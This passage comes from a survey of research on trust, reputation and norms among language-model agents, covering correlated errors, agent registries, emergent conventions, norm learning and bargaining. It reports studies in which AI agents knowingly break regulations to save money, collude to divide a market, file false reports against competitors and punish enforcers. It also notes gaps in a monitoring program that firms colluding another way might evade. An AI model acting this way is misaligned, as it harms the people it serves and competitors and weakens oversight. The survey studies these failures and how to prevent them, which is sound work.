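After ten more jobs, A's full record contains 12 good outcomes and 8 bad ones. The estimate from this record has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for one from a new record, so A is more certain of the full record's estimate even though it is less accurate. Forgetting old outcomes helps, but A would still need 22 jobs to learn what it could have learned at once from a notice by B's owner. Using TRAVOS would not have alerted A to the change either, because the confidence of 0.92 in B's score was based on the old model's record.

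A new prompt can have the same effect as a new model. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* that minor variations in a prompt can produce entirely different outputs. Even when nothing has changed, the same request may produce different results. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that books sensible flights around a conference once, but the next time books the return for the morning of the conference's last day because that flight is on sale.

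Copying is less of a problem and can even help. If a hundred copies of B run the same model with the same prompt and tools, their outcomes are all evidence about one program, so A can learn about it much faster than from a single agent. But the record misleads A as soon as the owner gives one copy different instructions.

### Ten witnesses that count as one

A could ask others about B, but witnesses are useful only if their errors are independent. Agents that run on one model tend to fail on the same questions even if they never communicate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured this for 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents. The correlation between two agents' correctness, ρ, ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. A standard formula from survey statistics converts it into the number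 of independent agents that would be equally informative:

Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

With the average correlation of ρ = 0.78, ten agents count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.78) = 1.25 independent agents. A could never raise this number above 1/ρ, or 1.28, by asking more agents. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, which probably raised the correlation. For the two models that reasoned before answering, ρ averaged 0.66, and ten agents would count as 1.4.

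Suppose ten witnesses running on the same model each report eight good outcomes and two bad ones for B. If A counts every report in full, B's score is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If A counts the ten as 1.25 witnesses, the score is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.11, almost the same as for a single report. This correction is rough because Fortuna and Bertalanič measured answers to test questions rather than ratings of other agents. But a rating also depends on judging whether an analysis is right, and agents running on the same model are likely to overlook the same mistake.

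Using witnesses that run on different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On 1,000 pairs, the nine models' votes were worth only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

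Using more accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Discussion makes the problem worse. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that after twelve rounds of debate, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered its answer alone. A should therefore collect reports before the witnesses talk to each other, and prefer one witness that checked B's figures by another method over several that only read them.

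### Proposals for lasting identities

Several designers want to attach an agent's record to something that outlasts the program. Liu proposes attaching it to a person together with a permanent ledger of tasks and promises. The person's agents are replaceable, and signed credentials show how far each may speak for that person. Reputation belongs to the person, who cannot shed it by starting a new agent. Liu admits that nothing stops someone from running several such identities, and relies on the resulting division of their reputation to discourage this.

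*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a more detailed identity that links an agent's operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks, its authority to pay and its past conduct. If B's model or software were replaced, A would see that the version had changed and could start a new record.

The two proposals suit different parts of trust. Whether B keeps its promises depends largely on its owner's interests, so its record of keeping them can reasonably stay with the owner when the model changes. B's ability to run an analysis depends on its model, prompt and tools, so A should keep a separate record of that for each version. A single score for B combines the two, so after every update it is wrong about one of them.

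An owner may still abandon an identity with a bad reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this choice for an agent that has cheated. If the agent keeps its name, its score falls but it retains some benefit from its long history, whereas under a new name it has to rebuild both its score and its history. The threat of losing a record therefore restrains established agents much more than new ones, which have little to lose.

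### A registry in use

The best evidence of use concerns ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores ratings from clients, and the validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. The standard started on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

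By 13 May 2026 it had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Xiong and colleagues collected them all:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
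| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were therefore placeholders, and most reviewers seemed to belong to groups of false identities. The validation registry was not yet operating on any of the three.

Even honest ratings would be hard to use. The standard lets clients record any quantity, so some ratings run from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and some are amounts of revenue. Ratings labeled "review" mix the first two scales. The registry averages the ratings a user selects without limiting their size, so one extreme value can outweigh all the others. Clients don't have to prove that they dealt with the agent, and submitting a rating typically costs less than six cents. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell along with the agent's record.

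The designers left scoring and filtering reviewers to other services, which they expected to appear later, so this is not a fair test of their whole plan. But it shows that agents need more than a public place to store ratings. The beta system and FIRE also need outcomes that are comparable and come from real dealings, and the registry guaranteed neither.

### Credentials and permissions instead of scores

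Because the ratings are so poor, A's owner could do without trust scores and instead verify who runs B and what B may do, and let software block everything else. If B can spend at most $50, A's owner cannot lose more than that through B's purchases, whatever B's motives are. A permission needs no history, so it also works for a newcomer or after a change of model. It is clearly better than a score for preventing a rare and disastrous failure.

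But B can stay within all its permissions and still return a wrong analysis, and a credential that names B's owner and model version does not show that the analysis is wrong. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* similarly argues that blockchain records make particular claims auditable but do not remove the need for trust.

Credentials can also make language models more likely to go along with their peers' wrong answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had models answer questions after a majority of their peers had given a wrong answer. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, and 23.5% when the peers were labelled as holding a safety credential. When one peer without the credential gave the correct answer, conformity rose to 35.8%. The models treated the credential as evidence that the peers knew the subject, although it concerned only safety.

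Whether agent A needs to estimate agent B's reliability depends on whether A can check B's work. If a program can easily verify the result, as Lean does for proofs, A can accept work from an unknown agent and needs a score only to avoid wasting time on unreliable agents. A statistical analysis is harder to verify, so A can use B's credential to confirm B's version, test that version on a few problems with known answers, and rely on permissions to limit the damage if the estimate is wrong.

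## Norms and conflict among language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but two agents with equal access to a computing slot still need a shared rule for which of them uses it today. The rule may arise from the agents' own dealings, or people may state it in a prompt, train it into the model or enforce it with software.

### Conventions that nobody designed

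Shoham and Tennenholtz showed in the 1990s that simple programs can settle on one of two equally good options by learning from random meetings. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models can do the same. They used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The main experiments had 24 agents and ten names, each a single letter. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and the results of its last five meetings, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

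Populations of each of the four models (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) agreed on a single name. All except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within 15 rounds, or about 360 meetings if each round has one meeting per agent. Populations of up to 200 agents took a similar number of rounds, so the number of meetings grew roughly in proportion to population size. This is close to the *n* log *n* meetings that Shoham and Tennenholtz had proved necessary for *n* agents.

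The models' early choices also resemble the classical learning rule, highest cumulative reward. In a game with two names, that rule prescribes keeping a name after a successful first meeting and switching after a failed one. A Llama 3.1 agent did so 99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively.

But the classical rule ignores what the options are called, so two equally good options are equally likely to win. In the language-model populations, some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents with no memory showed no preference. For the letters Q and M, the bias appeared by the third meeting. After two failures, one with each letter, a Llama 3.1 agent picks M 85% of the time if its last partner chose M, but picks Q only 45% of the time if its last partner chose Q. Agents therefore meet M more and more often, until the whole population uses it.

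*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied how this bias depends on the number of agents. Running thousands of models would have been too expensive, so the researchers made a table of how likely a model was to choose each of two words for all 1,365 possible memories, and used it to simulate agents. They tested eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model.

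Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse an individual preference. Single agents using different models had nearly the same tendencies for the words "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, all the populations that reached agreement settled on the same word as one another. This size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A designer who tests small groups may therefore see both outcomes and then deploy a large group that always produces one of them.

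Some large populations of Llama agents never settled on a word, for example when choosing between "less" and "more". Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem rules this out for agents that follow their rule, because an agent whose partners all agree with it never switches. A language model, however, occasionally picks the other word anyway. Flint and colleagues calculated that for this pair such deviations spread instead of dying out, whichever word the population had agreed on.

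An established convention can also be easy to overturn. Ashery and colleagues gave every agent a memory of meetings in which one name had succeeded, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. Theoretical models had suggested that 10% to 40% of a population must be committed to change a convention, and an experiment with people had found 25%. For the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population tended to favour. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name even without committed agents.

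These experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025, and every agent in a population ran on the same model. The prompts also asked the model to predict what a player would choose, not to play the game. The exact thresholds may therefore not apply to newer models or mixed groups. The results are still a clear exception to the classical guarantee that agents never leave a convention once they all agree.

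### Working out a norm from sanctions

A convention requires only matching behaviour, but an agent that follows norms needs further abilities. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) lists them as identifying the relevant norms, detecting violations, and deciding whether to comply after considering the consequences.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first ability by placing a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden rule. The community has 6 to 10 agents, including the newcomer, on a grid laid out as a place such as a café or a post office. The newcomer has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Whenever an agent breaks the rule, a red X marks that agent for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer's final belief about the rule goes into its prompt for new tasks, and it can't revise that belief during them.

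The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so a model cannot have learned them in training. Some forbid an area or a door, and others set a rhythm of movement, the shape of a queue or the order in which agents sit down. The table shows how often agents finished both parts of their task without breaking the rule, in the layout where they had learned it.

| Type of rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
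|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an agent may go | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100.0% |
| How or when it may act | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 84.8% |
| How it queues with others | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| How agents share resources | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All rules | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

Sol's score more than doubled when it had the rule, so most of its failures came from not inferring the rule. The best human result for each of 25 rules averaged 88.0%, so people can solve the tasks, but this average doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

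The models learned mainly from being penalised themselves. Their beliefs improved less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. In one run, Sol believed that agents must not move near members of other social groups. Although it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, it kept the belief until one of its own moves was penalised. If an agent like this joined A and C, it could watch them alternate days for weeks and still learn the rule only by taking the slot on the wrong day.

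It is less clear whether models that behave correctly have recognised a norm or are copying others. *Reading the Room* (2026) gave communities peculiar habits that were unrelated to the norm and disadvantaged any agent that copied them. An agent that understood the norm should have dropped the habits and kept the norm. Instead, most models became worse at both following the norm and doing their tasks, and Gemma 4 31B lost more than half its performance on each. The paper concludes that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

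Li and colleagues found less imitation in a stronger model, Sol. They retested it on eight rules it had followed perfectly, this time giving the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody penalised. Sol still followed six of the rules perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm. Imitation therefore does not explain all of Sol's success, although the sample is small and Sol already handled these rules well.

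Language models are better at detecting violations of a norm when they are given it in writing. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had GPT-5 mini judge whether agents had broken advertising standards, chatbot policies or fishing guidelines. It agreed with GPT-5.4, a more expensive judge, on 81% to 89% of agents, and its errors tended to be missed violations rather than false alarms. The two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement only approximately measures accuracy.

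### Obeying a rule that costs money

An agent that knows a norm may still decide to break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery.

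Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the regulation and the penalty. A company that cares only about money should comply if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $2,400. With a $2,400 fine and "unlikely" audits, it should break the rule. With a $7,200 fine, it should comply if the chance of paying is above one third, and the prompt described an audit as "likely". The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

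| Model | Required, no fine mentioned | Required, small fine unlikely | Regulation mentioned, not called a requirement | Optional, large fine likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |

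Mentioning a small fine made seven of the twelve models less likely to comply, although it gave them another reason to do so. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Cost does not explain everything, however, since Gemini rarely complied in the last case even though complying was cheaper.

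Pressure from managers and employees, and reports that other agents had broken rules without being punished, also caused many violations. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the rule appeared in the model's stated reasoning, so ignorance of the rule was seldom the cause.

A BOID agent uses a fixed ranking to choose between an obligation and a desire, so another agent that knows the ranking can predict its choice. Several of these language models had no such stable ranking, because they put the same regulation ahead of the saving under one wording but not under another. So even if A had left the slot free before, C could not count on A to do so again once A's owner had mentioned a deadline.

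### Sharing a resource

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tested whether groups of language models can preserve a renewable resource. Most groups failed, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which also calculates what a single planner could have achieved. Without that calculation, a collapse might only mean that demand was too high for anyone to sustain the resource. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) adds that groups running on weaker models did worse in GovSim, which scored outcomes but did not enforce them.

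Letting agents punish each other does not always help. In one experiment that *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews, Claude agents only occasionally spent resources to punish others and ended with somewhat higher scores, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. In another experiment, from 2024, agents could also punish those who failed to punish cheats. When their prompts made them bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and they punished the agents that tried to stop the cheating.

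*In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that such experiments usually tell the agents their payoffs and sometimes name the game, which a model may know from its training data. The results then show that models can sustain a norm that the experimenter's payoffs favour, but not which norms they would form if nobody specified the payoffs.

### Rules in the prompt and norms from training

A classical agent stores a norm as a formula, separate from its desires. A language model can be given a norm as a rule in its prompt, but it also acquires norms in training, which Bădică and colleagues describe as built into the model's statistics. A rule in the prompt is easy to read and change, so it suits local arrangements such as alternate days for the slot, which did not exist when the model was trained. A trained norm applies even when nobody has written it down, but only if it carries over to situations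 unlike those in training.

Developers train models both to respect the law and to help the user, and Okamoto and colleagues suggest that violations in their experiment may reflect a clash between these aims. Neither standard alignment benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted how well a model would comply. For example, the developers of Nemotron 3 Super and GLM 4.7 Flash both describe training their models to work as agents, but when the prompt required certified suppliers and mentioned a small fine, Nemotron complied every time and GLM only 62% of the time. An owner therefore has to test whether a model follows a trained norm in the setting where the norm is needed.

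Bad conduct can carry over from training to new situations. Ye and Steinhardt trained models on bad advice and insecure code, then put them in simulated markets and told them to follow the rules. These models broke the rules much more often than models trained on good advice and secure code. They also filed false reports against competitors, which nothing in their training had covered, and more training on bad advice and insecure code led to more false reports.

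Training a model to learn norms has had limited success. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions under some of the NormGym rules. On other rules of the same type, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### Bargaining without the Zeuthen strategy

Where no norm settles a dispute, agents have to bargain. The classical protocols require each agent to know what every deal is worth to both sides, and under the Zeuthen strategy the agent with the lower risk value concedes next. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that telling a language-model agent what its partner valued did not reliably get the agent a better deal. The agent described the partner's preferences accurately in its reasoning from early on, but it often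 offered the partner something the partner wanted without securing something it valued highly itself.

The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on what the outcomes were worth to each side. This differs clearly from the Zeuthen strategy, under which a more extreme opening can leave the deal unchanged. In the earlier dispute over the slot, A opened with an offer worth 8 to A and 2 to C, C's offer was worth 4 to A and 6 to C, and they ended at a deal worth 7 to A and 4 to C. If A instead opens with an offer worth 9 to A and 1 to C, A's risk is (9 − 4) / 9 = 0.56 and C's is (6 − 1) / 6 = 0.83, so A still has to concede first. They end at the same deal because it still has the highest product of utilities. Between language models, the more extreme opening would probably have moved the final deal in A's favour.

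In the tournament reported in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five leading models played both buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded to close the deal. It won the largest share of the gains and completed the most deals. Its behaviour resembles the monotonic concession protocol, in which agents start far apart and move closer. It would count as the Zeuthen strategy only if the risk values also determined who concedes and by how much.

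Language models may also respond to the cost of delay, which the Zeuthen formula leaves out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations in simulated supply chains. Negotiations averaged 3.1 rounds in the main experiments and 4.1 in a version where delay had no cost.

Language-model agents are easily persuaded, which makes them easy to exploit. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20%. It also cites a supply-chain study in which language models were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which made the results more efficient but less equal.

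The same paper proposes negotiating freight prices with a conventional program that calculates every offer using a classical theory of concessions and a language model that only writes the messages. A partner's claim to be desperate therefore cannot change the agent's price unless the program is designed to take such claims into account. But the owner has to supply the values the program needs, which is easier for a freight price than for a dispute with many issues.

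### Sanctions in a simulated market

Some researchers have enforced rules from outside the agents, as the electronic institutions of the 2000s did. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on two simulated firms run by language models. In each round, the firms decide how much of each of two products to make, and the price of a product falls as their total output of it rises. In earlier experiments, such firms had learned to divide the market, each leaving one product to the other, although nobody had told them to and they could not exchange messages.

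The new experiments compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program watched the public market data and applied penalties from a published list:

1. **Warning.** A firm that shows signs of collusion receives a notice.
2. **Fine.** If the signs continue, the firm loses 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round.
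3. **Suspension.** As a last resort, the firm cannot produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm that resumes competing can earn credits that reduce its fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose penalties so that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size should be at least the profit from colluding. If dividing the market brings in an extra 200 in profit and the program detects it half the time, the penalty must be at least 400.

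They ran each arrangement 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in different pairings.

| | No ban | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings, though the institution intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, imposing 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Unlike AMELI, which blocked invalid messages before they took effect, this institution let firms choose any output and penalized some choices.

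These fines worked, but the small fines in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment often backfired. The purchasing assistants only read about a fine, which was unlikely and no larger than the saving. The firms actually lost money, and a fine could take a whole round's profit. An institution with weak penalties might do worse than one that only states a requirement.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The program penalised firms for concentrating on one product, and the collusion score measured much the same thing, so firms that colluded in another way might still have scored well. Firms in the third arrangement also received a notice of their status every round, while the written ban never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

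### When agents report each other

A market program can read public data, but many violations are discovered only if other agents report them. In their 1998 simulations, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci assumed that such reports were honest. Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens when reports are dishonest. Their agents advertised products, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake, and could report each other for breaking the rules. Half were bad agents, either because of their training or because they were prompted to win aggressively.

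If every report led to removal, bad agents could eliminate honest competitors. Among the advertisers and chatbots, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. When the fishing simulation used aggressive prompts, false reports removed most agents within three rounds. In the same simulation, the bad agents produced by training instead reported mostly real offenders. They had a selfish reason to report accurately, because a competitor that takes too many fish harms every other agent.

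Ye and Steinhardt then compared five procedures. The table gives the results for the bad agents produced by training. A score of 1 means the procedure does no better than removing agents at random, and a higher score means it removes more bad agents for each good one it removes.

| Procedure after a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
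| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same, but remove the reporter if the report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The fourth procedure uses a version of the beta reputation system. A reporter starts with a score of 2/3, and its score after *v* valid and *f* false reports is (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*). An agent can exploit this by mixing valid reports with false ones. With three of each, its score is still 5/9, or 0.56. The fifth procedure counts each false report more heavily than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the same agent scores 5 / (3 + 3 + 18) = 0.21, and its reports count for much less.

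No procedure was best in every test, but the fifth came first or second in 11 of 12. Removing agents that filed false reports worked best against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it was harsh on honest agents that made mistakes, and in the chatbot test above it did worse than chance. Growing penalties are therefore the better choice for an owner who doesn't know what kind of opponents to expect. The results still depend on the model that checks the reports, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive it.

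### Commitments and accounts as proposals

Other institution-like designs have less evidence. Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, treats financial regulations as hard constraints on the joint decisions of a group of reinsurance agents. Dong, who works for a reinsurance analytics company, reports that in a synthetic environment this produced steadier prices and better reading of contract clauses than a single language model did. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, ran 87,480 simulations of a system that traces violations to the responsible agents and adjusts their rewards. Violations typically fell by about 12%. These agents learned by reinforcement and did not use language models, so the result may not apply to agents whose rewards nobody can adjust while they work.

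Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) return to Singh's commitments in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. In their example, a testing agent commits to providing test results to a coding agent once the coding agent submits its changes. If the testing agent fails to do so, the violation automatically creates a new commitment, such as one to pass the job to a human reviewer. A language model would translate informal promises into this form. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents but have not yet run their planned experiments on norms and commitments.

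Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that agents should also be able to demand explanations from each other. An agent would report what it did, answer questions about it, and then receive a judgement, which could be a sanction or an instruction to work differently. B could then show that its analysis was late because the slot was occupied, a reason that a reputation score does not record. B would also have a reason to invent excuses, so A would need independent records to check them against.

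Gürcan and Challenger (2026) warn in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that language models alone do not guarantee that commitments persist. They recommend storing commitments and norms outside the model and adding the relevant ones to its prompt before each decision. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. In the case of A and B, B's prompt would still include its commitment to provide the analysis even after its earlier conversation with A had dropped out of the prompt.
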